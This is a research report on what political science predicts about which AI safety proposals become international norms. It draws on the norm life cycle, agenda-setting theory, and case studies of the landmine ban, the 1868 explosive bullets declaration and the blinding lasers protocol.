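# Which AI safety proposals become international norms: what agenda-setting research predicts

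## How political scientists explain which proposals become international norms

An international norm is a shared standard of proper behaviour for states. Some norms are written into treaties, like the rule that armies must spare medics who treat the wounded. Others spread before any treaty required them, as women's right to vote did. Governments, researchers and campaigners have proposed AI safety measures that would need the same kind of acceptance to work across borders, and three of them recur in debates. Mandatory evaluations would require developers to run structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Red lines would prohibit certain AI behaviours or uses whatever their benefits. Compute caps would limit how much computation anyone may use for training.

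Most ideas for new international rules never reach negotiations. Political scientists have studied why since at least the 1980s, mostly through campaigns about weapons, human rights and the environment, and few of them had AI in mind. Much of what they know comes from successful campaigns, which makes it harder to use for prediction.

### What counts as a norm, and what counts as success

The standard account is Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), which defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. Here the actors are states, or a particular kind of state, such as liberal democracies. Those who break a norm meet disapproval and usually feel obliged to explain themselves, so researchers can look for these explanations as evidence of a norm. When the United States explained in the 1990s why it had to keep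 landmines in Korea, its explanation was evidence that a norm against landmines was forming, because states rarely justify conduct that nobody questions. A norm need not seem good to people who don't share it, and slavery, for example, was supported by norms.

Finnemore and Sikkink distinguish the existence of a norm from the behaviour of states, because a researcher who infers the norm from behaviour cannot then test whether the norm changed that behaviour. Campaigners and scholars also use "success" for at least four outcomes that need to be distinguished. A proposal reaches the agenda when decision-makers give it serious attention. States endorse it when they adopt a declaration or resolution that creates no legal duty. It becomes binding law when enough states ratify a treaty for it to enter into force, though only for the states that joined. States comply when they do what the norm requires,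 whether or not they signed anything. A government can ratify a treaty and violate it, or follow its rules without joining. Even full compliance may not reduce the original danger, because the rule may address the wrong thing.

Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, makes much the same distinction for domestic policy, where reaching the agenda, adoption and implementation are separate phases and many proposals fail between one and the next.

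Price (2003), in *Transnational Civil Society and Advocacy in World Politics*, reviews seven books on campaigners who work across borders and considers whether a norm that states adopt only in words is worth having. Weak agreements may introduce norms that strengthen later. Amnesty International, for example, built campaigns on principles that states had already accepted in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. But weak agreements may also teach governments that they need not take international law seriously. Price finds more support in the books for the first view, though he says nobody can confirm it without studying the weak agreements that faded.

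### The norm life cycle

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the development of a successful norm into three stages (emergence, cascade and internalisation) and argue that different actors with different motives drive each stage.

During emergence, norm entrepreneurs, who may be people, organisations or states, try to persuade a first group of governments. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker deeply shaken by the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross and pressed for the first Geneva Convention. Commanders already regarded captured medical staff and supplies as spoils of war, and the Red Cross had to convince them that protecting the wounded was compatible with winning. Finnemore and Sikkink find it very hard to explain such people without empathy, altruism or belief in an idea, though they add that many entrepreneurs come to understand their interests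 differently rather than act against them. Entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from, and the organisation shapes the norm. At the World Bank, many staff economists resisted norms about poverty and basic needs because they could not quantify the costs and benefits.

A tipping point separates a norm's emergence from its cascade, and Finnemore and Sikkink say it rarely comes before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. Their main evidence is women's suffrage. By 1930, 82 years after the Seneca Falls convention on women's rights, twenty states had given women the vote, roughly a third of those then in existence. About forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. The landmine ban also fits, with about 60 states supporting it in May 1997 and a treaty by December.

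The one-third figure is a weak predictor. Few norms tip before a third of states (about 64 of today's 193 UN members) support them, but a norm with that much support may never tip. Finnemore and Sikkink say that scholars have no theory of why norms tip and no criteria for predicting where or when they will. Both of their cases succeeded, so the cases cannot show how many proposals reached a third and went no further.

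Which states adopt a norm also matters. Critical states are those without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose. France and Britain were critical to the landmine ban because they produced landmines, while a country that neither made nor used them was not. A state can also be critical because of its moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. A cascade needs some critical states but not all of them, and the landmine ban spread even after the United States declined to join.

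During the cascade, persuasion on the merits gives way to what Finnemore and Sikkink call socialisation. States that have adopted the norm praise those that follow and censure those that do not, sometimes with sanctions or aid attached, while campaign groups and international organisations monitor and publicise compliance. Governments respond because they want legitimacy abroad, which also helps them at home, where citizens judge their rulers partly by what other countries say of them. They also want to belong, and their leaders want to be well thought of. Women's suffrage illustrates this change in motive. Before 1930 no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, but after 1930 countries did so without such pressure.

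The last stage is internalisation, when a norm becomes so ordinary that nobody debates it. Much of this happens through professional training, which teaches doctors, soldiers and lawyers what to value, and the rest happens through habit. Few norms get this far, and Finnemore and Sikkink stress that the sequence is not inevitable.

If early adopters join because they were persuaded and late adopters join because other governments have, then late adoption is weaker evidence that a government intends to change its conduct. A long list of signatories gathered quickly may therefore be poor evidence that they will comply.

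### Which problems attract campaigns

The life cycle model describes what happens to a norm once somebody promotes it, but doesn't explain why people organise around one danger and ignore another. Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink gave the best-known answer in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), a study of networks of campaigners in several countries. They argued that two kinds of issue win support across cultures: bodily harm to vulnerable or innocent people, especially where a short chain of causes connects the harm to someone responsible, and the denial of legal equality of opportunity. In support, Finnemore and Sikkink note that the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded, while a powerful temperance campaign, which many of the same people organised, never reached a tipping point. Norms against smoking and drinking grew stronger later, when the public learned about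 second-hand smoke and fetal alcohol syndrome and saw that these habits could harm innocent people.

Richard Price's work on chemical weapons is evidence against this. He argues that gas is no more terrible than other weapons, yet states singled it out. If he is right, the severity of an injury is not enough to create a norm, and campaigners also have to act. Part of their work is framing, which means presenting a problem as a particular kind of harm with a particular remedy. Opponents of female genital cutting made little headway while people called the practice "female circumcision", because many societies value male circumcision. They gained ground when they renamed it mutilation and campaigned against it as a form of violence against women.

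The new name also tied the practice to human rights norms that governments had already accepted. Price calls this grafting, or attaching a new norm to an established one. The ban on chemical weapons drew support from an older prohibition on poison. A norm against extrajudicial killings emerged quickly once Amnesty International put the issue on the international agenda, because the underlying human rights standards did not have to be debated again. Price counts grafting among the most powerful findings in the books he reviews. It has limits as a forecasting tool, since a skilled campaigner can build a connection that nobody saw beforehand. A theory of "cultural fit" that ignores this predicts that large changes will not happen.

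Even a visible harm that grafts well onto an existing norm may not attract a campaign. Carpenter (2011), in *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, observes that since the early 1990s campaigners have won bans on several weapons while at least as many comparable ones have drawn no scrutiny. She attributes this mainly to the best-connected organisations within a network, rather than to norm entrepreneurs or states. When one of these gatekeepers takes up an issue, others follow, but an issue it declines rarely gains support, however good the case. Carpenter's account corrects the picture of the heroic individual entrepreneur, but it leaves open how gatekeepers choose. The campaign against autonomous weapons provides some evidence on this.

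Security is a hard field for campaigners. In *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, Krause (2014) reviews campaigns on issues from landmines to nuclear abolition. His preliminary conclusion is that campaigners need uncertainty among policymakers, room to reframe the issue, substantial resources and strategic partners.

### Policy windows

None of this explains why a proposal that has been neglected for years suddenly gains support. The American political scientist John Kingdon addressed this question in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of how issues reach the agenda in the United States. He described three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as a problem that government ought to fix, often because of a disaster or a shocking statistic. In the policy stream, experts develop and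 refine proposals, often without a particular problem in mind. The politics stream consists of elections, lobbying and shifts in public mood.

A policy window is a period when the three streams coincide, and a proposal can then advance quickly if someone is ready to join them. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe these windows as often fleeting. Because attention moves on, a proposal that experts begin to draft only after a crisis will usually arrive late. Not every crisis opens a window. Thomas Birkland, whose work Signé summarises, found in 1998 that the effect of such events depends on how clear their causes and harms are and on whether organised groups are ready to use them.

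According to *Alive and Kicking at 40* (Zohlnhöfer and Herweg, 2024), Kingdon wrote only about agenda-setting in one country, and other scholars extended his model to final decisions and international politics. The most useful extension for international norms splits Kingdon's policy window in two. In the agenda window, a problem and a solution become a proposal. In the later decision window, political leaders have to find a majority, using concessions and package deals to win over actors with a veto or to get round them. A proposal can therefore be welcomed onto the agenda and still not be adopted.

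An obvious weakness of the framework is that analysts can easily find a window after the event. Literature reviews have identified 645 scholarly articles that applied it between 2000 and 2022, and Zohlnhöfer and Herweg concede that much of the earlier work consisted of isolated case studies. Researchers have since written testable hypotheses. The central one is that change becomes more likely when a window opens, the streams are ready and an entrepreneur pushes for it, but the analyst must still judge when a window is open.

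### Norm antipreneurs

For years, researchers rarely studied the opponents of new norms. In *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change*, Bloomfield (2015) argues that scholars unbalanced the field and biased their choice of cases by giving norm entrepreneurs, the promoters of new norms, a special status. He calls an actor that defends existing practice against a proposed norm a norm antipreneur. Where that practice is entrenched, antipreneurs have advantages that the literature had underrated. Promoters have to win over many governments and keep them together through years of drafting, while defenders only have to prevent agreement, which a single determined delegation can do in a forum that works by consensus. Because many governments neither embrace a norm nor reject it outright, Bloomfield adds two roles between promoter and defender, the competitor entrepreneur and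 the creative resister.

The balance between the two sides may also have changed since the campaigns that supplied most of the evidence. In 2003, Price wondered whether the treaties of the late 1990s owed something to the left-of-centre governments then in power across the Western democracies. *Challenges and Opportunities for Transnational Advocacy* (Hall, Reiners and colleagues, 2025) reports that 130 countries now restrict non-governmental organisations' access to foreign funding, and that campaigns against liberal norms have copied the methods of campaigns for them. Digital tools have made campaigns cheaper to start for both sides.

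### Eight predictors

These strands of research overlap and use different words for similar things. Asking the same questions about each case makes it easier to compare AI proposals with weapons treaties and environmental agreements. The eight questions below are this report's own synthesis of the research. Nobody has tested them as a set, and they are not weighted by importance.

- *Harm.* Is the injury visible, and can people trace it to someone responsible? Identifiable victims and a short causal chain count in favour. A forecast of injury counts for less than a photograph of one.
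- *Fit.* Does the proposal attach to an accepted norm or to an existing problem? Grafting covers accepted norms. Problem linkage covers the other case, in which sponsors present a proposal as the answer to something governments already want solved, as happened with ozone-depleting chemicals.
- *Clarity.* Can drafters define the thing, and can outsiders see breaches? Finnemore and Sikkink cite several scholars who hold that clear and specific norms work better than complex ones. The two halves of the question can have different answers, since a thing that is easy to define may also be easy to hide.
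- *Cost.* What do adopters give up, and do substitutes exist? The relevant cost is the one that falls on the states and firms that have the thing or want it. A ban costs nothing to a country that was never going to build the weapon.
- *Sponsor.* Do a central organisation and a core group of states back the proposal? Carpenter's gatekeepers supply the first half of this and the early adopters of the life cycle the second.
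- *Venue.* Can objectors veto it? Sponsors have some choice here. Signé describes "venue shopping", the practice of moving an issue to whichever forum gives it a friendlier hearing, though a friendlier forum may be one that the objectors have left.
- *Critical states.* Does the norm work without the holdouts? Some norms do good in proportion to the number of states that join. Others achieve almost nothing until two or three particular governments agree.
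- *Timing.* Is there a policy window, and has the practice become entrenched? The two parts often pull against each other, because visible disasters tend to come after a practice has spread and acquired defenders.

Harm, fit and sponsor do most to explain which proposals reach the agenda, while venue matters chiefly when states decide whether to write a rule down. Cost and critical states matter most for compliance and for whether the norm achieves its purpose. A proposal can therefore score well on the first few predictors and become a popular declaration that changes very little. Campaigners may improve a proposal's fit by reframing it, but they can seldom do much about its cost.

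### The rival view: power and interest decide

Many scholars of international politics would say that most of this list matters little, because power and material interest decide which rules states accept and campaigns only endorse the result. Realists make this argument about the power and interests of states. Another version stresses the power of corporations and capital, and a third treats moral activism as a likely cover for self-interest. Proponents of all three would expect strong states to back norms that require little of them or hurt their rivals, and weak states to sign on to norms that require nothing of them or that their patrons urge on them.

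Some of the evidence for this view comes from scholars who study norms. In *Moral Victories*, one of the books Price reviews, Susan Burgerman accepts that a major power with overriding security or economic interests in a country can block the enforcement of human rights there. Price also raises the possibility that campaigns work best where they are least needed, against governments that already care about their reputations. Bloomfield suggests, as a preliminary hypothesis, that the anti-whaling side won in the 1980s because it had much more economic and diplomatic weight than its opponents, which apart from Japan were all fairly small states.

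There is also good evidence against the view that state interests and power explain which norms spread. Finnemore and Sikkink chose women's suffrage as a case partly because states had no obvious interest in promoting it. Matthew Evangelista, in the book that Price rates the most convincing of the seven, tested his account of Soviet arms control against explanations from military pressure, economics and American policy. He also documented scientists who influenced Soviet leaders even while telling them the opposite of what they wanted to hear. Several campaigns have won treaties without the great powers, though Price asks whether some of those may prove hollow victories. Finnemore and Sikkink would reject the choice between norms and interests, because following a norm can be self-interested and norm entrepreneurs calculate coldly how to change what others want.

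That reply is fair, but it makes the two views harder to tell apart, and the difference matters for prediction. If the rival view is right, the other six predictors should add little once we know how much a proposal demands of states and whether critical states support it. Two kinds of cases can therefore separate the views: states that accept a real burden although no powerful government pushes them to, and proposals that fail even though they demand little.

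## Landmines: a ban won without the largest military powers

The 1997 landmine ban is a good test of these two views because 122 states signed it without the United States, Russia or China. No great power pushed other states to join, and the United States, the strongest power, asked for exceptions and then refused to sign.

Anti-personnel mines are small explosives that go off when a person steps on or comes near them. Armies laid them to slow infantry and stop enemy soldiers from removing anti-tank mines, and often left them in the ground when the fighting ended. Campaigners for a ban were asking governments to give up a weapon that most armies already held.

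### From six organisations to a treaty

Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992. They included Human Rights Watch, the French aid group Handicap International, the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation and the Mines Advisory Group (MAG), a British charity that clears minefields. Several had treated mine victims or fitted them with artificial limbs in countries such as Cambodia. Jody Williams, an American activist, coordinated the campaign, which asked for a total ban rather than better rules on mine use.

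A protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty of 1980, already limited how armies could lay mines. Governments met in Vienna in 1995 and in Geneva in 1996 to strengthen it. The convention works by consensus, so any state could block a ban, including those that relied on mines most. In May 1996 the governments settled for an amended protocol. It required mines to contain enough metal for a detector to find them, and mines outside marked and guarded fields to destroy themselves after a set time, though states could put off some of these duties for nine years. It also defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to be set off by a person, and campaigners feared that producers would use the word "primarily" to relabel their products. The same convention later became the forum for talks on autonomous weapons, with similar results.

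Canada then took the issue to a new forum, hosting 50 states and 24 observers in Ottawa in October 1996. At the close, its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty, which most of the diplomats present had not expected. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), Canada's Library of Parliament attributes the approach to a partnership with civil society groups, a coalition of like-minded small and middle powers, and a decision to avoid the UN's consensus-bound disarmament bodies.

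Austria drafted a treaty, and governments revised it at meetings in the first half of 1997. They negotiated the final version in Oslo that September under rules that let a two-thirds majority adopt it. The United States came to Oslo and asked for an exception for Korea, a longer transition and permission to keep the anti-personnel mines that protect its anti-tank mines. The other delegations refused, and the United States did not sign.

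Timing also helped the campaign. Diana, Princess of Wales, walked through a partly cleared minefield in Angola in January 1997 with the world's press watching, and she died the day before the Oslo conference opened. In October the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the Peace Prize to Williams and the campaign. Nobody could have planned all of this, but a draft text was ready when public attention peaked.

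The treaty opened for signature in Ottawa on 3 December 1997, and 122 states signed within two days. It entered into force on 1 March 1999, faster than any earlier multilateral arms treaty. Members promise never to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances". They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their mined land, and they may not attach reservations. The treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine drops the word "primarily".

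Moving the negotiations from Geneva to Oslo produced a stricter rule, but one that doesn't bind the main military powers. Objectors took part in the Geneva talks and could weaken the rule there, and the United States, Russia and China all later joined the modest amended protocol that resulted. The objectors could not weaken the Oslo rule and had no reason to accept it.

### How campaigners made mine users justify themselves

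In *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), Price used the landmine campaign to explain how groups outside government changed the way states prepare for war, even though governments guard their authority most closely in security policy. He identified four techniques these groups used.

The first was to generate information. Governments kept few records of mine victims, but Red Cross surgeons and aid workers saw them daily. The Red Cross estimated in the mid-1990s that mines killed or injured about 2,000 people a month, and its figures led people to see routine military equipment as a humanitarian emergency. Some of the numbers were weak. The Nobel Committee repeated an estimate of more than a hundred million mines in the ground, but later official estimates were considerably lower. Policymakers accepted the larger figure partly because no other estimate was available.

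Campaigners also recruited states. By 1997 the coalition had grown to over a thousand organisations, whose national branches lobbied their own governments. Belgium passed the first national ban in 1995. During the Geneva talks, campaigners kept a public list of governments that supported a ban, which gave undecided ministers a group to join. Some states later put campaigners on their official delegations.

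The third technique was grafting the ban onto existing norms. The laws of war already required armies to distinguish between soldiers and civilians, but a mine can't tell a child from a soldier and may explode decades after the war. Opponents responded that the rule forbids indiscriminate use, and that an army that fences and maps its minefields can arguably comply with it. Campaigners replied that few armies did so in practice, and that the harm came from the weapon itself. They also drew on the existing stigma against chemical weapons.

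These steps made it possible to take the fourth, shifting the burden of proof. At first, campaigners were expected to show that the suffering mines caused outweighed their military value. By 1997, users had to explain in public why they needed mines, and many could not do so convincingly. The Red Cross helped with a 1996 study of mine use in 26 conflicts since 1940, which found little evidence that anti-personnel mines had decided any of them. Serving and retired officers endorsed the study, so defence ministries could not dismiss it as the work of amateurs.

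Price's account explains well how landmines went from a neglected subject to an urgent one, though it explains less well why the same arguments persuaded Belgium and South Africa but not India or China.

By Finnemore and Sikkink's count, support for the ban doubled from about 60 states in May 1997 to 124 in December, slightly more than the number that signed at the ceremony. This fits the idea of a tipping point, but Axworthy had also set a date for the signing, and a deadline will produce a sudden jump in support even without a tipping point. The figures alone can't separate the two effects.

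*Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development* (Petrova 2019) offers another account of those months, based on the landmine treaty and the 2008 convention that banned cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Petrova argues that a norm can also take off because great powers oppose it, whereas scholars usually suppose that norms spread because great powers back them or despite their opposition. In her account, the cascade of states adopting the norm starts earlier than the standard model allows. Early supporters join because they want to lead, rather than to copy their peers or escape criticism, and campaigners reward them with public praise.

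This helps explain Canada's behaviour. A middle power can lead a negotiation, and get the credit, if the United States rejects it, but not if the United States already dominates it. Austria, Norway, Belgium and South Africa had the same opportunity. Both of Petrova's cases ended in treaties, so they show that great-power opposition can help a campaign, but not how often it does. Great powers also oppose many proposals that fail.

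### Did the ban change behaviour, or was it cheap?

In *Norms without the Great Powers* (2015), the political scientist Adam Bower argues that a treaty can change what counts as acceptable conduct even when the strongest states reject it. Those states still have to deal with allies and publics that have accepted the rule, so breaking it hurts them politically. On this view, the landmine treaty should influence what the United States, Russia and China do, as well as which states ratify it.

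The American record supports him best. For three decades after the Gulf War of 1991, the only known American use of anti-personnel mines was a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002. President Obama decided in 2014 to give them up outside Korea. President Trump cancelled that policy in 2020, and President Biden restored most of it in 2022. In November 2024 the Biden administration decided to send mines to Ukraine, and survivors protested at the treaty's review conference in Cambodia, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). The United States has not internalised the norm, since its policy changes with each administration, though each change did need a public defence.

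Other evidence supports Bower less. The United States stopped exporting these mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, so the treaty doesn't explain all of its restraint. Russia used mines in Chechnya after 1999, and India and Pakistan mined long stretches of their border in 2001 and 2002. Global Rift's judgement that the major holdouts largely avoided the weapon for years is fair for the United States but overstates Russia's restraint.

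People who explain norms by interests argue that most signatories gave up very little. The Cold War had ended, and few of them expected to defend their own territory against an invading army. Many had never made mines. Mines were old, cheap and replaceable, and a government could gain a humanitarian reputation by destroying some stock. Canada destroyed its last 92,551 mines in the year it signed. The states that expected to need mines mostly stayed out, among them Russia, China, India, Pakistan, both Koreas and the United States, which wanted them to defend South Korea.

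This explains much of the membership list, but some states accepted a real burden. Italy, which had been one of the world's largest landmine exporters, closed its industry. Finland has a land border of about 1,300 kilometres with Russia, and its army had planned to defend that border with mines. It joined in 2012, though no great power had asked it to, and destroyed more than a million mines. But it joined thirteen years after the treaty entered into force, when it and Poland were the last two European Union members still outside.

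The treaty could also do good without the largest powers, because mines mostly hurt people in the country where they are laid. When Mozambique or Croatia clears its land, its own farmers are safer, regardless of what China stockpiles. Global Rift, citing the campaign's annual survey, Landmine Monitor, reports that 94 states have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in total, and that 32 members have cleared every known minefield, most recently Croatia. More than fifty states once produced anti-personnel mines, but in recent years the survey has listed about a dozen producers.

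Membership stands at 162 states. Landmine Monitor (2025) counted 166, five have left since, and Lebanon joined in May 2026.

The recent rise in casualties is poor evidence that treaty members are breaking their promises. At least 6,929 people were victims of mines and other explosive remnants in 2025, about 10 per cent more than in 2024 and the most since 2020, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). Some 84 per cent were civilians. The total has roughly doubled since falling to about 3,500 in 2013, but it is still less than a third of its mid-1990s level if the old Red Cross estimate is anywhere near right. Much of the recent rise depends on where wars are being fought. Myanmar, which never joined the treaty, had 1,891 casualties, and Syria, also outside it, had 1,602, many of them people returning home after the fall of the Assad government. Armed groups, which a treaty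 between governments does not bind directly, laid new mines in twelve countries, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The count also includes casualties from unexploded shells, which the treaty does not cover.

### The withdrawals

No state left the treaty for a quarter of a century. Five have now left, and all of them border Russia or its ally Belarus.

| State | Became a party | Gave notice | Left |
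|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 2003 | June 2025 | December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | June 2025 | December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | June 2025 | December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | July 2025 | January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | August 2025 | February 2026 |

The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving the mine ban treaty in March 2025, and Finland announced its own plans to leave two weeks later. All five countries cited the security situation in their region. In a statement carried by Counter-IED Report, Finland said it had reassessed its defence needs after Russia's attack on Ukraine and remained committed to the treaty's humanitarian aims.

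Finland's forces have since asked domestic firms about making a million mines, close to the number Finland destroyed a decade earlier, with production to begin in 2028. Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026) puts the planned budget at about €100 million and reports that around half a dozen Finnish companies have the capacity. Poland also plans to manufacture mines, and Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) puts the two countries' combined plans in the millions. Once factories and stocks exist, rejoining the treaty will be more expensive for a future government.

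Ukraine, a party since 2006, could not leave the treaty while at war with Russia. A state can withdraw on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, the withdrawal takes effect only after the war is over. In July 2025 Ukraine instead notified the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty, which the text does not provide for. Its foreign ministry argues that Russia has used mines extensively since 2014 and that their mass use since 2022 has given the aggressor "an asymmetric advantage". Landmine Monitor calls the suspension unlawful, and its latest edition found that Ukrainian forces had used anti-personnel mines.

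Ukraine's difficulty may have influenced its neighbours. A rule that blocks withdrawal during a war is meant to bind states when they are most tempted to leave, but it also gives a threatened government a reason to leave while it is still at peace. The Baltic states, Finland and Poland left in peacetime, though it is uncertain how much the rule affected their decisions, since they would probably have wanted mines anyway.

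The interest-based view predicts this pattern well. The mines were no less cruel in 2025 than in 1997, the definition had not changed and the campaign was still active. But doing without mines had become riskier, and the members that left were those for whom the risk had risen most. They had also joined late, which fits the suspicion that late adopters are less firmly committed. However, a long border with Russia may have made these states both slow to join and quick to leave, so their late joining may not be evidence of weaker commitment.

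Military need does not explain everything, though. Russia had been using mines in Ukraine for eleven years, the last three during a full-scale invasion, before any member gave notice of withdrawal. Norway has stayed in the treaty although it also borders Russia. Its border is short and far to the north, and because it hosted the Oslo conference, leaving would mean repudiating its own achievement. Lebanon is another exception. It has long suffered from mines, and it joined during an active conflict on its own border. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Lebanon Joins Global Anti-Landmine Treaty, Reinforcing International Norm in Challenging Times* (2026) quotes the convention's president, who called the decision a "clear and timely message" about protecting civilians.

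The states that left gave formal notice and explained their reasons. They have not argued that anti-personnel mines are an ordinary weapon again, and Finland still endorses the treaty's purpose. Finnemore and Sikkink treat justification as a sign that a norm exists, so by their test the norm survives. But it now has an exception for states that feel threatened by a neighbour who uses mines, which is when governments most want them. If more members claim that exception, the ban will hold mainly among states that had no use for the weapon. So far, 161 of the 166 states that Landmine Monitor counted in 2025 remain members, though one of them, Ukraine, says the treaty does not currently apply to it.

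## Explosive bullets and blinding lasers: bans adopted before wide use

The landmine campaign had photographs of victims and surgeons who counted them. Many AI proposals have no such evidence because they address systems that nobody has built or harms that have not yet happened. Arms control specialists use the term "preventive prohibition" for a ban that states adopt before a weapon or practice comes into wide use. Governments have seldom adopted one. Two of the clearest cases are the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned small explosive projectiles, and a 1995 protocol banning lasers designed to blind. Russia proposed the ban on explosive bullets, and Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) did most to bring about the ban on blinding lasers.

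### A bullet for ammunition wagons

In 1863 Russian military authorities invented a rifle bullet that exploded when it hit something hard, so that a single soldier could blow up an ammunition wagon. By 1867 they had a version that also exploded on soft surfaces, including the human body. According to *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*, an entry in the Swedish legal database lagen.nu, the Russian government did not want to use this bullet or let another country gain an advantage from it. In May 1868 it proposed an international ban.

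No army had yet used the new bullet on soldiers in large numbers, so supporters of a ban had no casualties to cite. They compared it instead with poisoned weapons, which everyone already condemned. In UK Parliament's record of a House of Lords debate that July, the Earl of Malmesbury, speaking for the government, called the bullet "a diabolical invention" and classed it with poisoned arrows. He thought the version designed for use against wagons was perfectly fair. Earl de Grey and Ripon agreed about poison but urged caution, arguing that mechanical skill was one of Britain's main sources of military power and that the delegates should not give up that advantage.

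Armies saw a use for the explosive bullet. It fitted ordinary rifles, and the inventor of the British version expected every army to adopt it. But the explosion added little against a person, because an ordinary bullet was generally enough to put a soldier out of the battle. The parties based their legal argument on this. In the preamble, printed in the ICRC's *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*, they declared that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and that weapons that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men" go beyond that aim.

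Prussia wanted the conference to consider new weapons in general. Britain and France would discuss only the bullet, as Britain relied on technology to make up for its small army. Russia hoped to keep the version meant for use against wagons, but nobody could be sure that soldiers would use it only against wagons in battle. The delegates therefore banned every explosive or inflammable projectile under 400 grams, a limit that separated bullets from artillery shells. Nineteen states signed in December, about seven months after Russia's first proposal.

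Those states accepted less than the preamble suggests. The ban applies only in wars between parties, and it lapses if a non-party joins either side. Britain insisted on this condition, which left it free to use explosive bullets in most of its colonial wars. The first Geneva Convention, of 1864, had no such clause. Governments that thought the injury too cruel for any war would have had no reason to allow it against people outside the treaty.

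### Gas victims and laser weapons

Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. Armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide missiles, but Sweden was concerned about beams aimed at people's eyes. The eye focuses the beam onto the retina, which can burn in a fraction of a second. Binoculars make the injury worse, and surgeons cannot repair it. When Sweden and Switzerland raised the matter at an international Red Cross conference in 1986, most governments thought such weapons were science fiction, as Doswald-Beck (1996) recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. Doswald-Beck worked on the ban as an ICRC lawyer and was therefore not a neutral observer.

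Between 1989 and 1991 the ICRC held four meetings of engineers, eye specialists, psychiatrists and lawyers to answer officials who said it was better to be blinded than killed. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) argued that about half of wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days, but a laser blinds permanently, and sight supplies 80 to 90 per cent of a person's sensory stimulation. It added that the enemy would probably then shoot the blinded soldier, so the laser would make killing easier rather than replace it.

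In September 1994 the ICRC published an eight-page brochure called *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918 ... Lasers 1990s?* Its cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, so readers could see a familiar injury even though lasers had hardly any victims. The World Blind Union and the Blinded Veterans Association also supported a ban. *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) compares the laser campaign with the later one on autonomous weapons and counts the fear of losing one's sight among the laser campaign's three main frames.

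Lasers had a few reported victims before the ban on blinding lasers. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) reports that an American soldier in the 1991 Gulf War saw a flash from an Iraqi bunker while looking through a rangefinder and lost the sight of that eye. The ICRC called him one of the first known victims. *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters, 1996) counts at least two American laser injuries in that war. In a seminar at Oxford University, Neil Renic distinguished rules that states make before anyone has used a weapon from rules they make while its use is still limited. The laser ban falls close to the line between the two.

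Governments took more interest once the weapon was for sale. In spring 1995 Norinco, a Chinese arms company, advertised a portable laser that could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. The US Army was about to order the Laser Countermeasure System, a rifle-mounted laser that the Army said could burn a retina from 3,000 feet. Doswald-Beck writes that these products helped the campaign because ministries could no longer assume the danger was far off.

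In January 1995 only the United States delegation opposed a protocol on blinding lasers outright. Human Rights Watch described ten American laser weapon programmes in a report that May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry, in July. The Pentagon reviewed its policy but kept buying, and on 31 August it awarded a $16.8 million contract for the rifle-mounted laser. The next day Perry announced that his department prohibited lasers designed to blind permanently, and on 5 October his deputy cancelled the programme. Eight days later, governments in Vienna adopted the protocol by consensus at the same conference that failed to agree on landmines. Negotiations took only four half-day sessions, though Sweden had first raised the idea 22 years earlier. The protocol took effect in July 1998 (Acronym Institute, *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force*, 1998), and more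 than a hundred states have accepted it.

The negotiators moved quickly partly because they asked little of armies. They banned the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to permanently blind people, whether or not they wear ordinary glasses. Ten states wanted to ban production too, but four objected that this would require inspections, which there was no time to negotiate. The protocol also exempts blindness that results incidentally from other military lasers, including those aimed at optical equipment. Human Rights Watch had warned about this before the conference, since a laser fired at binoculars blinds the person holding them without damaging the binoculars. Armies kept their rangefinders and target designators, which mattered far more to them than blinding weapons.

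### How timing helps and hinders a ban

A 2025 article in *International Affairs* compares these two bans with early attempts to restrict aerial bombing. Its main claim is that early regulation has value even when it fails, because it gives later negotiators rules and arguments to build on.

The article identifies two ways in which timing affects a campaign. First, it affects shock, the public outrage that campaigners use to overcome opposition. Before a weapon has been used widely, there is little to be outraged about, and governments that want it can dismiss the danger as hypothetical. Campaigners then have to invoke something people already abhor, as the ICRC did with the gas victims of 1918. Second, timing affects beliefs about military usefulness. Before a weapon has been used in battle, governments can only guess at its value, and they often guess wrong. A state that expects to gain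 from the weapon will resist a ban, and a state that fears a rival will gain may support one out of self-interest.

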